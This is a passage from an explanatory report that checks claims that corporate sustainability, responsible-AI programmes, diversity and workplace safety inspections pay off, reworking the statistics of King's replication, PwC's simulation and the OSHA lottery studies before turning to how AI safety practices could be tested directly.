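The easiest fix is to choose cases by a stated rule that was set before the results were in. A consultancy could describe the first five clients that started the programme after a certain date, or pick five at random. Hidden choices can also undermine large statistical studies. A well-known study of corporate sustainability, for example, used undisclosed interviews to decide which firms to remove.

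The consultancy should also publish counts of results across all its clients, which it can do without identifying any of them. It might report, for instance, that of the 50 firms that started the programme in 2025, 14 launched products faster a year later, 21 saw no change, nine became slower and six gave up. Leaving out the six would be a serious error. The FTC gives the example of a diet whose users typically lose 35 pounds if they stay on it for six months, though only a fifth of those who start it do. The FTC also warns that a few extreme results can distort an average. If one client cut its development time by two years, the median (the middle client's result when all are ranked in order) would be more useful to a new buyer than the mean.

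At least one of the published cases should be a failure, described in as much detail as the successes. Suppose two similar banks each merged its oversight procedures and only one sped up. Unlike two success stories, this pair may reveal a condition that the programme needs in order to work, such as developers who already trust the risk team.

Some facts will have to stay confidential, but an independent party can check them for the reader. NASA does part of this job in aviation. Its analysts see the names, phone the people who filed the reports when something is unclear, and combine reports of the same event before removing identifying details, so that one incident doesn't look like several. NASA then destroys the original reports, which would be a mistake for anyone verifying a commercial claim, because the originals might be needed to settle a later dispute.

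An auditor checking a consultancy's cases could begin with its invoices, since a client list from the marketing department might leave out the failures. The auditor would confirm that each firm exists and that none appears under two descriptions. They would compare each case with dated records from the firm, such as launch dates before and after the change, and note any other event that could explain the improvement. The published report would give the counts and list what the auditor checked, but would not include names. The consultancy would probably have to pay for this work, so it should agree in advance on a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and disclose it.

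Even verified counts need to be compared with how many clients would have grown strongly without the programme. The ratio of 187 for 20 successes among 50 clients assumed that 20% would have. If the consultancy attracts ambitious firms, 40% of which would have grown strongly anyway, we would expect 20 successes even if the programme had no effect.

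## Rework the numbers behind the headline

When researchers describe their data and methods, other people can repeat the analysis, which nobody can do with an anonymised case. Readers without the data can often still test a headline with a calculator. Both kinds of checking have weakened well-known claims that good conduct pays, including PwC's claim about responsible AI.

### Ninety sustainable companies and their twins

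*The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance* (Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim, 2014) compared 90 American companies that had adopted many environmental and social policies by the mid-1990s ("High Sustainability") with 90 that had adopted almost none ("Low Sustainability"). It reported that the first group had significantly better stock returns and accounting profits over 18 years. Someone comparing developers with and without testing teams could use the same design.

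The result spread quickly. Andrew King, a strategy professor at Boston University who later tried to replicate it, recalls in *Why Harvard Business School Keeps Producing Research Scandals* (2026) that Al Gore and the investor David Blood cited a draft in the Wall Street Journal six weeks after it appeared online. Other publications have since cited the study more than 6,000 times.

Eccles and colleagues built their two groups in four steps:

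1. They took 675 non-financial companies from a database for 2003 to 2005 and scored each by the share of the listed policies it had adopted.
2. They traced the history of the 168 companies in the top quarter through old reports, websites and more than 200 interviews with executives. They kept 90 that had adopted many policies by the mid-1990s and dropped 78. Of those, 70 had mostly adopted the policies after 1999, and the other eight had histories that nobody could establish.
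3. From the bottom half of the ranking they kept 269 companies that had existed since the early 1990s.
4. They paired each of the 90 with one of the 269 that was in the same industry and had looked similar in 1993.

The researchers judged similarity by a propensity score, the estimated probability that a company belongs to the High group given its size, return on assets, sales relative to assets, debt, and share price relative to book value. If a chemicals company in the High group scores 0.62, its best match is the Low chemicals company with the score closest to 0.62.

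The pairing seemed to work well. In 1993 the High companies had average assets of $8.6 billion and a return on assets of 7.9%, compared with $8.2 billion and 7.5% for the others. The groups had also performed about equally well over the previous three years, which is fairly good evidence that success didn't come first.

The sample also included only companies that survived from 1993 to 2010. When King (2024) applied this rule in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, it removed 194 of 630 companies. Eccles and colleagues acknowledged that survivorship bias might explain why both groups beat the stock market, but argued that it could not affect the difference between them because both had to survive. That is true only if the policies didn't change how widely companies' results varied. Eccles and colleagues partly addressed this by checking defaults between 2004 and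 2010, and found no systematic link with the policies.

Dropping the 70 late adopters could also have biased the comparison. If companies adopt such policies once they can afford them, some of the most successful companies without policies in 1993 would have adopted them later and been dropped from the Low group. Eccles and colleagues tested this too, and found that past profits did not predict which companies adopted more policies.

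### What a dollar became

Eccles and colleagues reported how much $1 would have grown from the beginning of 1993 to the end of 2010, based on stock returns and on two accounting measures, return on assets and return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' stake). A value-weighted portfolio gives large companies more weight, while an equal-weighted one counts every company the same.

A total over 18 years is hard to judge, so it helps to convert it to a yearly rate:

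yearly rate = (final value)^(1/18) − 1

For the value-weighted High portfolio this is 22.6^(1/18) − 1, or 18.9% a year, against 16.4% for the Low portfolio.

| Measure | $1 in High companies | $1 in Low companies | Gap per year, in points | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock return, value-weighted | $22.6 | $15.4 | 2.5 | Significant at the 5% level |
| Stock return, equal-weighted | $14.3 | $11.7 | 1.3 | Reported as significant at the 10% level |
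| Return on assets, value-weighted | $7.1 | $4.4 | 2.9 | None reported |
| Return on assets, equal-weighted | $3.5 | $3.3 | 0.3 | None reported |
| Return on equity, value-weighted | $31.7 | $25.7 | 1.4 | None reported |
| Return on equity, equal-weighted | $15.8 | $9.3 | 3.4 | None reported |

The study's most quoted figure is a lead of 4.8% a year in stock returns. Eccles and colleagues calculated it by first subtracting the return that each portfolio would be expected to earn from its exposure to four known patterns in the stock market, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. This adjustment is standard and may well be right, but an investor who had simply held the two portfolios would have seen a gap of about 2.5 points, the figure in the first row.

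The accounting rows are stranger because they assume that a company's yearly return on assets compounds like interest, although no investor can reinvest in a company's assets on those terms. King found no precedent for the measure after asking finance professors at four universities and searching the leading journals.

For a manager, the equal-weighted rows are more useful than the value-weighted ones. The High companies' assets averaged $8.6 billion with a standard deviation of $22 billion, so some must have been many times larger than the rest. A few of the largest companies could determine most of a value-weighted result.

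### Eighty-eight close matches

Eccles and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had repeated the analysis using only pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.01, a type of limit called a caliper. This excluded only two of the 90 pairs. A common rule of thumb would have set the caliper for this study at about 0.06, so the other 88 pairs were apparently extremely close matches.

King used the same limit and found nine on average. Some industries had more High companies than Low ones, so a full set of pairs was impossible at any caliper.

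A rough calculation shows why 88 was implausible. The 269 possible partners belonged to about 29 industries, or roughly nine per industry. King's figures imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.24, and evenly spread scores with that standard deviation would cover a range of about 0.83. A band of 0.01 on either side of a company's score takes up 0.02 / 0.83, or 2.4%, of that range. The chance that at least one of nine partners falls inside the band is therefore

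1 − (1 − 0.024)⁹ ≈ 20%

That gives about 18 matches for 90 companies, and fewer when two companies need the same partner. King simulated the matching 500 times under idealised conditions and found between 12 and 20 pairs, never 88.

The number of close matches matters because the comparison depends on the twins being alike. Nine pairs are too few to learn much from, and with 90 loosely matched pairs, the difference in returns might reflect some other difference between the companies.

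### Sixteen hundred versions of one study

King had no access to the interviews, so he couldn't tell which 90 of the 109 candidate companies had been in the High group. He drew 90 of them at random 400 times and matched each draw using four different calipers, from 0.01 to 0.5, which gave him 1,600 versions of the study. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis. They run many defensible versions of a study and look at the whole range of results instead of choosing one.

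In about three quarters of the versions, the High companies had better stock returns than the Low ones. But the difference wasn't statistically significant in any of the 1,600, whether King weighted the companies by value or equally. The three quarters figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the versions share most of their companies and tend to agree for that reason alone.

On accounting returns, the High companies did significantly better in ten versions and significantly worse in 109. King used ordinary yearly returns for this part because he couldn't reconstruct the compounded ones.

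He then reran everything with random labels, using a random number to decide which company in each pair to call High. If the real sustainability labels carry information, they should produce clearly stronger results than the random ones.

In an invented example, five developers with testing teams are each paired with a similar developer without one. Their leads in growth are +6, +4, +3, −1 and −2 points, an average of 2. If testing teams make no difference, each lead could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Five of the 32 possible combinations of signs give an average of 2 or more, so an average lead at least this large would arise by luck about 16% of the time.

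King got similar results from the shuffled and real data. The real labels produced more positive differences in stock returns, which he calls a hint of a signal, too weak to rule out chance. For accounting returns, the shuffled labels produced at least as many significant results in favour of High companies as the real labels.

Sustainability may still affect returns. In a typical run with the tightest caliper and equal weighting, the High companies led by 0.41 points a month, more than twice the 0.18 in the original study, but the result was not significant because so few pairs remained. A test this noisy could easily miss a real advantage. King also ran an analysis without pairing, which let him use far more companies, and again found no sign that the High companies did better. On one of the three measures, they did significantly worse.

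### The missing "not"

Eccles and colleagues reported that the High companies led in equal-weighted stock returns by 2.3% a year after adjustment, and that this lead was "significant at less than 10% level". King recalculated the significance from the published numbers and found that the second claim couldn't be true.

The High portfolio had earned 0.57% a month more than expected and the Low portfolio 0.39% more. Each figure was reliably above zero, but this doesn't mean that they were reliably different from each other. The uncertainty of a difference combines the uncertainty of both numbers:

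standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

Suppose each figure is just significant at the 0.1% level, meaning it is 3.29 times its standard error. The standard errors are then 0.173 and 0.119, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.173² + 0.119²) ≈ 0.210. The difference is only 0.18. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

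Eccles and colleagues published ranges for the significance of each figure, not the standard errors, so King also calculated a range, 17% to 39%, assuming that the two portfolios' random movements were unrelated. If the portfolios tended to move together, the difference would be more certain than he calculated.

The authors told the journal, Management Science, that the sentence contained a typo and should have read "NOT statistically significant". But the same claim also appears in the introduction of the manuscript that Harvard keeps online, so either the word was left out twice or the error was copied from one place to the other.

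### One success in six attempts

Without that result, only one of the study's six financial comparisons had a valid significance test in its favour. One success sounds better than none, but at the 5% level each test has a 5% chance of giving a significant result when there is no effect. The chance of at least one false alarm in six independent tests is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The six comparisons weren't independent, because they all used the same 180 companies. The true chance was therefore probably somewhat lower than 26%, though still above 5%. All six differences favoured the High companies, but related measures can easily agree by luck. Return on assets and return on equity both depend on the same profits, and the equal-weighted and value-weighted figures describe the same companies, so the chance of all six favouring the High companies by luck is higher than the 1 in 64 for separate coin tosses.

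A strict way to allow for six tests is to divide the 5% threshold by six, so a result counts only if luck would produce it less than 0.8% of the time. King calculated that luck would produce the one remaining result somewhere between 0.05% and 21% of the time, so the published figures don't show whether it would pass.

The chance of at least one false alarm rises quickly with the number of comparisons, reaching 64% with 20 and 92% with 50. A survey that covers ten safety practices and two business outcomes already allows 20 comparisons, and whoever writes the press release can report just one of them.

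Honest researchers can also run many tests without reporting them. King admits that during two years at Harvard he ran "statistical model after statistical model" looking for results that fitted an exciting idea, until a doctoral student pointed out the problem. He eventually abandoned the project.

### An incomplete correction

King says that the authors did not reply to his emails, and that Management Science rejected his comment on the study after reviewers objected to its tone. He then posted on LinkedIn about the missing "not". Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim (2025) corrected the sentence in a one-page erratum.

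The description of the matching method took longer to correct. In the summer of 2025, King filed research-integrity complaints with Harvard Business School and London Business School, alleging that nobody could have carried out the method as described. The authors then acknowledged that they had misreported it. According to King's Trellis article *A landmark sustainability study was wrong. Correcting it took two years*, they said the description belonged to an exploratory study they had cut to save space, and that a few sentences had stayed in by accident. King objects that these sentences appear in the earliest available draft and that no available draft contains the exploratory study.

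London Business School, where Ioannou works, cleared him of "intentional falsehood" because he had neither handled the raw data nor run the analysis. It found poor practice but called the problem minor. King disagrees, because the quality of the matches determines whether the results mean anything. Harvard told King it would not disclose whether it took any action.

The Journal of Management Scientific Reports published King's replication in 2025. In February 2026 its editor announced a commentary by the original authors and a reply by King (Kraimer, 2026, *JOMSR February 1 published*). King wrote that by July 2026 the authors had still declined to correct the description of the method in Management Science. A reader who finds the study there can learn about the missing "not" from the erratum, which doesn't cover the matching.

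The critic's numbers need checking too. In the Trellis article, King writes that the study found sustainable companies beat the stock market by roughly 40% a year for 20 years, but the study contains no such figure. Its best portfolio beat the market by about 12% a year after adjustment. After 18 years, the High companies' $22.6 was 47% more than the Low companies' $15.4, so King may have mistaken this total lead for a yearly rate. The error doesn't affect his replication, but it makes the original claim sound far less plausible than it was.

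### How PwC got an incident rate of 2%

PwC's 4% comes from simulated companies, so a reader can't trace it to real ones but can check what went into the simulation. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues compared a full responsible AI programme with legal compliance alone over five years, in tens of thousands of scenarios. One of the 22 variables was a company's chance of having a harmful AI incident, which they estimated at 2% a year.

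They started from 233 incidents that people had reported to a public database in 2024, and from an estimate that about a million medium-sized and large organisations use AI. They then assumed that the database receives only one in ten of the incidents that become public, and that incidents which never become public are ten times as common as those that do:

(233 / 1,000,000) × 10 × 10 ≈ 2.3%

The reported incidents alone give a rate of 0.02%. The other 99% of the final figure comes from two multipliers of ten, which Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues describe as assumptions. Many incidents probably go unreported, but nobody knows whether ten is right for either multiplier. If both were 3, the rate would be about 0.2%, and if both were 30, it would be 21%.

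The starting figure is also uncertain. The database covers any event that involved an AI system and harmed somebody or something. Some of those events may not have involved a medium-sized or large organisation, and one organisation may have had several.

2% is not obviously too high, given that 8% of organisations reported an incident to McKinsey. But a reader who sees only "up to 4%" can't tell that it depends on a number that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

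### How much of the 4% comes from trust

Suppose that 2% is right. In the simulation, a full programme cuts the chance of an incident by up to half, and the most severe incidents wipe out as much as 50% of a company's value. If every incident were that severe, the programme would save each year

(2% − 1%) × 50% = 0.5% of the company's value

Over the five simulated years that comes to about 2.5%, still less than 4%. That estimate is also far too generous, because most incidents aren't the worst case and the simulated companies recover. Those with a full programme regain 90% of their earlier value in seven weeks and 95% in 13 months. The others take 25 weeks to reach 90% and don't reach 95% before the simulation ends.

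A better estimate of the lasting damage is therefore 5% of a company's value with the programme and at most 10% without it:

(2% × 10%) − (1% × 5%) = 0.15% of the company's value a year

That is about 0.75% over five years, less than a fifth of the largest reported gain. Investors who looked further ahead would value avoiding incidents more, so this calculation can't show exactly how much of the gain came from avoiding them. But it suggests that most of the gain came from something else.

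The most likely source is the "trust halo", an increase of up to 7% in employee and public trust for simulated companies with full programmes. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues don't publish either the value this adds in scenarios without incidents or the formula that converts trust into revenue. Their largest gains are 7% in trust and 3.5% in revenue. If both occurred in the same scenario, each 1% gain in trust would add 0.5% to revenue. If the true effect were half as strong, the revenue gain would fall to about 1.75%.

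Trust reportedly accounted for 31% of the variation in performance among companies in PwC's own research, a correlation of about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31). That is a strong link, but if PwC used a correlation like this to set the effect of trust on revenue, it may have built the halo effect into the simulation.

It helps to sort the numbers by where they came from:

| Origin | Numbers in PwC's article |
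|---|---|
| Counts and surveys | 233 reported incidents in 2024; about 78% of medium-sized and large enterprises use AI |
| Assumptions | The two multipliers of ten; a full programme costs an extra 10% of the AI budget |
| Results of the simulation | Up to 50% fewer incidents; up to 7% more trust; revenue up to 3.5% higher; valuation up to 4% higher |

The halving of incidents occurred in hypothetical organisations, although the article's statement that organisations with a robust programme "reduced the frequency" of incidents can read like an observation of real ones. The effectiveness of responsible AI was one of the 22 variables, so the reduction depends at least partly on how effective PwC's experts thought such programmes were.

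The words "up to" also matter, because 4% is the top of the range. Gains were smaller in heavily regulated industries. In American financial services, for example, a full programme cut the risk of an incident by a third instead of a half. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues don't report the middle result, which would be more useful to an ordinary company.

A simulation like this can still be useful because it shows which unknown numbers matter most, and a company can replace some of them with its own. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be "directional rather than exact". But even the direction depends on the assumptions, because a company that gains nothing from trust and rarely has incidents could lose money on the programme.

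### McKinsey's diversity studies

McKinsey published four studies between 2015 and 2023 that linked racial and ethnic diversity among a company's executives to higher profit margins. Like the sustainability study, they offered a business case for something many people already favoured on moral grounds.

Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, tried to reproduce the result. According to City Journal, McKinsey refused to share its data, so Green and Hand built their own dataset from the companies in the S&P 500 at the end of 2019. They used McKinsey's measure of diversity, which rises as executives are spread more evenly across groups. They found no statistically significant link between diversity and profit margins, or between diversity and other financial measures such as sales growth or total shareholder return, from 2015 to 2019.

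They also objected that the financial results came from the years before the diversity figures, so even a strong link could be reverse causation. *Does Diversity Deliver Better Firm Financial Performance* (Hand and Green, 2021) notes that McKinsey quietly acknowledged the problem of causation in its reports. In public, however, Vivian Hunt, who co-wrote the first three reports, said that diversity was "driving real business results".

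The replication has limits. McKinsey studied large companies that it chose from several countries, while Green and Hand studied American ones. Green told Legal Insurrection that the two teams may also have classified executives' ethnicity differently. He said the conflicting results could have a reasonable explanation, but that nobody outside McKinsey could identify it without the data. The replication shows that the link didn't appear in a large and obvious group of companies where one would expect to find it if it were general, but it doesn't show that McKinsey miscalculated.

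McKinsey did not become more cautious after Green and Hand circulated a first version of their criticism in 2021. *Discernment matters even more* (2024) quotes McKinsey's next report, from November 2023, as calling the business case "the strongest it has been since we've been tracking".

### Questions to ask about a published number

A reader can check a consultancy's report against most of these questions in an afternoon and send the author any that it doesn't answer.

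- **How many firms were there at each step?** Besides the firms that disappeared, count those that the authors removed by judgement, and ask whether they knew the firms' results at the time.
- **Did anyone test the difference itself?** "Firms with testing grew significantly and firms without it did not" is not a test of whether the two groups differed.
- **How many comparisons did the researchers make?** Count the practices and outcomes in the questionnaire, not just those in the headline, and multiply the two numbers. If the report doesn't include the questionnaire, ask for it.
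- **Does the result survive other reasonable choices?** Ask what happens with equal weighting, a different start year or a looser match. Researchers who have tried these can usually answer at once.
- **What is the gap per year?** A total over 18 years and a yearly lead can differ by a factor of ten or more.
- **Which inputs did somebody measure?** In a simulation, take the least certain assumption, divide it by three, then multiply it by three, and see whether the conclusion holds. If the formulas aren't public, ask the authors to do it.
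- **Has anyone outside repeated the analysis?** Search for the title together with "replication" and "erratum", and check whether the authors share their data. If they can't share it for legal reasons, they can still publish their code and let an independent researcher run it on the original data.

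## See how safety was tested in other industries

Researchers can study the cost of preventing harm more easily in workplaces than in AI. Accidents at work are common enough to count, governments have recorded them for decades, and some regulators choose at random which workplaces to inspect. In two large studies, inspections appeared to reduce injuries without detectable damage to business, but in a third study, safer organisations were more likely to close.

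Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones would be misleading, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. These workplaces start with more injuries, and their injuries tend to fall after a spike even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can give "highly inaccurate results" even with matching and statistical controls. A lottery avoids this problem by choosing workplaces at random. Researchers call it a natural experiment when a regulator runs the lottery for its own reasons and they use the results later.

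### California's lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 that had no such inspection. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees. The researchers matched them by industry and region, then by number of employees, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

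The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often order firms to keep more complete logs, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. After OSHA, the federal regulator, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

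After inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, relative to the matched firms. The 95% intervals in the abstract appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs, so inspections probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers found no significant effect on sales, employment, payroll, credit ratings or firm survival.

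In congressional testimony with the same title, Levine (2012) called the study a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's evidence-review service, rated its causal evidence only "moderate". Cal/OSHA had chosen the inspected firms by lottery, but the researchers didn't have the list of firms in the lottery. They couldn't tell which firms had entered and not been picked, so they chose their comparison firms from all firms without a recent inspection.

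Some firms in the comparison group may never have been in the lottery. Others may have been picked and then skipped, because inspectors had some discretion. If inspectors tended to skip firms that were winding down, for example, the comparison group would contain too many failing firms, and inspections would seem to help firms survive more than they did. CLEAR still had some confidence in the result because both groups had similar levels and trends before the inspections.

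### The federal lottery

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the kind of list that was missing in California. OSHA ranked hazardous workplaces each year by their injury rates. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, reports that the sample included 13,251 workplaces from lotteries between 2001 and 2010.

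The establishments that the software picked had 3% fewer serious injuries (those that kept somebody off work) over the inspection year and the next three years. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The 3% is an intention-to-treat estimate, which means it compares every establishment the lottery picked with every one it didn't, whether or not an inspector came. OSHA inspected only about 80% of those it picked. Leaving out the rest would make the comparison unfair, because an establishment that closed before the inspector arrived would drop out of the inspected group, while a similar one in the other group would still count as a closure.

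Intention-to-treat measures the effect of being picked, which is smaller than the effect of an inspection if some inspections never happen. As in the Illinois wellness trial, researchers can convert one into the other:

effect of an inspection = effect of being picked / (share inspected among those picked − share inspected among the others)

Arnold Ventures reports a 4% effect, which is roughly 3% / 0.8. This calculation assumes that OSHA inspected none of the other group, but it inspected 24% of that group within three years. Based on Johnson and colleagues' online appendix, the gap in inspection rates between the groups averaged about 50 percentage points over the five calendar years beginning with the lottery. They put the effect of being picked at 3.5% over this period, and 3.5% / 0.5 is 7%. Their published estimate for each inspection is higher, at 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over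 five years. Figures of 3%, 4% and 9% can therefore all describe the same lottery.

The longer period also changed whether the result was statistically significant. An estimate of 3.5% with a standard error of 1.7 points gives a p-value of about 0.04. Someone who treats 0.05 as the border between "works" and "doesn't work" would have changed their mind, although the estimate had barely moved.

This study's main weakness is that employers reported their own injuries. An inspection might make them keep better records, or it might make them hide injuries to avoid another visit. Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis excluding workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, and the estimate rose slightly, to 4%.

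They also checked whether the threat of inspection made uninspected workplaces safer, which would have hidden part of the benefit of inspections. Workplaces with injury rates just above OSHA's cut-off were much more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that were not inspected, injuries were about the same on both sides of the cut-off.

Arnold Ventures says the study found no significant effect on any business outcome, including sales, employment and survival, but gives no ranges for these results. Johnson and colleagues had included business outcomes in the plan they published before the analysis, but left them out of the journal article. Without the ranges, readers can't tell whether the effect was close to zero or the data were too noisy to show one.

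### Safer organisations that closed sooner

Mark Pagell and six colleagues followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014. In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), they reported that organisations with safe workplaces had significantly lower odds of survival. Those with injury claims lasted up to 56% longer than safe ones, according to Fisher College of Business in *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the team had expected the opposite, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

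The researchers measured safety using disabling-injury claims, in which a worker misses at least three days of work or may be permanently disabled. Employers find such injuries harder to hide than minor ones. But these claims measure outcomes rather than safety practices, and a small, careless organisation can go years without a serious injury.

Organisations that last longer have more time to record an injury. Suppose that each year every organisation has a 10% chance of closing and an independent 5% chance of a disabling injury claim. Organisations that ever have a claim then last 15.9 years on average, and the rest last 6.9. This is immortal time bias, as with the late safety boards, and it makes injuries seem to help organisations survive.

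To avoid this problem, researchers have to compare organisations of the same age and count a claim only from the date it occurs. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* describes claims by the quarter and cites work on methods for handling characteristics that change over time. The researchers probably knew about the problem, but these details don't show how they dealt with it. Anyone who wants to rely on the 56% should first check the study's methods section to see how they did.

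Even a correct analysis of timing would leave other explanations for a link between injuries and survival. Busy factories run overtime, which causes injuries, and are unlikely to close, while factories about to close have fewer people at work to get hurt. Pagell and colleagues controlled for growth, staff turnover, output per worker, industry and calendar time, sometimes using indirect measures. These controls should remove some of the bias, but perhaps not all.

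Among organisations with more than 100 employees, those with claims were more likely to survive than similar ones without claims, unless their claims exceeded about $9 million in a quarter. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claims tended to harm small, young or fast-growing organisations.

*New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business* (2019), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, says that safe organisations had a lower chance of survival "because it costs to be safe". That may be true, but according to Fisher College of Business, the data did not show why. The study measured survival, so the college's own article goes too far when it says the study refuted the idea that safety generally improves profits.

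### What a null result can rule out

A null result is one in which researchers find no statistically significant effect. To interpret it, look at the 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The intervals for California were:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
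| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |
| Share of firms closed by 2006 | 1.2 points lower | 4.2 points lower to 1.8 points higher |

The first three rows come from Levine's testimony. The last is a rough calculation from the closure rates he gives, 4.4% of inspected firms and 5.6% of the others.

These results are good evidence against the claim that inspections destroy many jobs, because a fall in employment of more than 0.5% doesn't fit the data well. They are much weaker evidence about sales, because an inspection could have lowered or raised the average firm's sales by 8% and the study might still have reported no significant effect. The closure rate could have risen from 5.6% to 7.4%, an increase of almost a third.

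A second calculation shows how large an effect must be before a study is likely to notice it. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level:

smallest effect the study can reliably detect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. For sales that is 17.2 / 3.92, or 4.4 points, so the true effect would have to be about 12% to be detected reliably. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so reliably detecting a 1% change in sales would take about 150 times as many firms, or more than 120,000.

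Someone who wants to show that a practice is harmless should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then check whether the interval excludes it. If the limit were 5%, the California study would rule out a loss that large in employment and payroll, but not in sales.

### No detectable loss is not a profit

The business outcomes measured in California did not include profit. A firm could have spent $50,000 on machine guards, kept the same customers and employees, and earned $50,000 less.

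Levine nevertheless told Congress that inspections save employers "billions of dollars a year". He began with the average firm's workers' compensation costs of $25,253 a year. A 26% reduction saves $6,566 a year, or about $33,000 over five years. He then added $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of direct costs, which raised the five-year saving to between $98,000 and $197,000. The $2 to $5 range came from an insurer's survey of executives, so at least two thirds of the total rests on their impressions. Levine also didn't subtract what firms spent on fixing hazards.

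The direct saving is also too small for the study to detect in the business results. Levine's figures imply an average payroll of about $2.3 million, so $6,566 is roughly 0.3% of payroll, while the interval for payroll was 5 percentage points wide. Inspections could easily have paid for themselves or lost money without showing up in these data, and Levine said he couldn't rule out unintended harm to employment or earnings.

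The case for inspections is stronger if it counts the benefits to workers. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs employers, workers and everyone else about $53,500. Preventing 2.4 of them is worth about $128,000, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Society may well have gained even after subtracting a generous estimate of what employers spent on repairs. But this social return doesn't show how much of the gain went to the employer.

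### How all three results could be true

The two lottery studies measured what happens when an inspector makes a hazardous workplace somewhat safer. Pagell and colleagues compared organisations with very different injury records, whatever the reason for the difference. The first improvements to a dangerous workplace may cost little, while running an exceptionally safe one may cost a lot.

The results would be compatible even if safety did shorten an organisation's life. Suppose, generously, that inspections eliminated all claims at 9% of the Californian firms, and that this made those firms 56% more likely to close. The overall closure rate would rise from 5.6% to about 5.9%, a change too small for the study to have detected.

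An average close to zero can also result from gains at some firms and losses at others. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after a surprise inspection with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker later employed about 5% more people than the unfined plants and were about half as likely to close, a drop of roughly 0.5 percentage points. Plants with higher fines employed about 1% fewer people than the unfined plants and were 70% more likely to close. If 58% of the fined plants had low fines, the two effects on closure would average out to about zero.

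Watson attributes the difference to what each plant had to fix. Protecting workers from lead often requires little more than washing contaminated clothes, and it prevents illness that costs the employer money. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires expensive air filtration and prevents harm that is serious but rare. The average fine was $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride.

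Inspections can raise profits only where managers have overlooked a cost or benefit. Otherwise, managers would already have made every profitable repair, and an inspector could only force them to make unprofitable ones. Watson's comparison doesn't rely on random selection, though, and a plant with many serious violations may have been likely to run into trouble anyway.

The three studies and Watson's paper fit the modest conclusion that only some safety improvements pay for themselves, and that firms left alone will tend to neglect the rest. The Oregon result is the least certain part of this evidence because it has the most possible explanations besides the cost of safety.

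### What carries over to AI

When factories or AI firms cause harm, other people bear much of it. Workers' compensation makes employers pay part of the cost of injuries through claims and premiums. AI firms face no equally routine charge for harming strangers, so they may well get a lower financial return on safety than factories do.

Serious accidents are also rare at most individual firms, so a clean record is weak evidence of how careful a firm is. The problem is worse for AI. The establishments in the federal lottery had very high injury rates, and those that OSHA didn't pick averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year. PwC assumed a rate of one harmful AI incident per 50 firms a year. If that rate were right and a practice halved it, researchers would need about 2,300 firms with the practice and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

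There may be that many enterprise adopters, but there are far too few developers. Suppose researchers compare ten developers that test their models independently with ten that don't, and growth has a standard deviation of 40 points in each group. The 95% interval for the difference would extend at least 35 points on either side of the estimate. A practice that raised or lowered growth by 30 points would probably produce a null result.

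Workplace researchers could also count something with a fairly settled definition. A disabling injury leads to a claim whether it happens in a bakery or a sawmill, but two firms may disagree about whether a chatbot's bad advice was an incident at all. Anyone studying AI monitoring should still do as the Californian researchers did and look for a record that the monitoring doesn't affect, such as refunds or insurance claims.

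Compulsory inspection is the hardest feature to reproduce. OSHA's inspectors arrived unannounced at workplaces that hadn't asked for them, while many AI safety practices are voluntary. Levine describes how evidence from volunteers can mislead. Workplaces in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industry's average, but they need a below-average rate to join and to stay in. If 100 average firms adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still see their injuries fall by luck. Only those firms could join, so the programme would appear to have made them safer. An AI safety certificate that excludes firms with recent incidents would have the same flaw. A researcher could correct it only by also following the firms that adopted the required practices but failed to qualify.

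## Test AI safety practices directly

Researchers can copy an AI model, train or organise the copies differently, and give them all the same tasks. That makes it much easier to approximate the counterfactual for a model than for a firm, because nobody can rerun a bank's last two years without its oversight committee. Two teams ran such experiments in 2026. Both found practices that made AI behave more safely, but neither measured revenue.

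### Training that carries over to new situations

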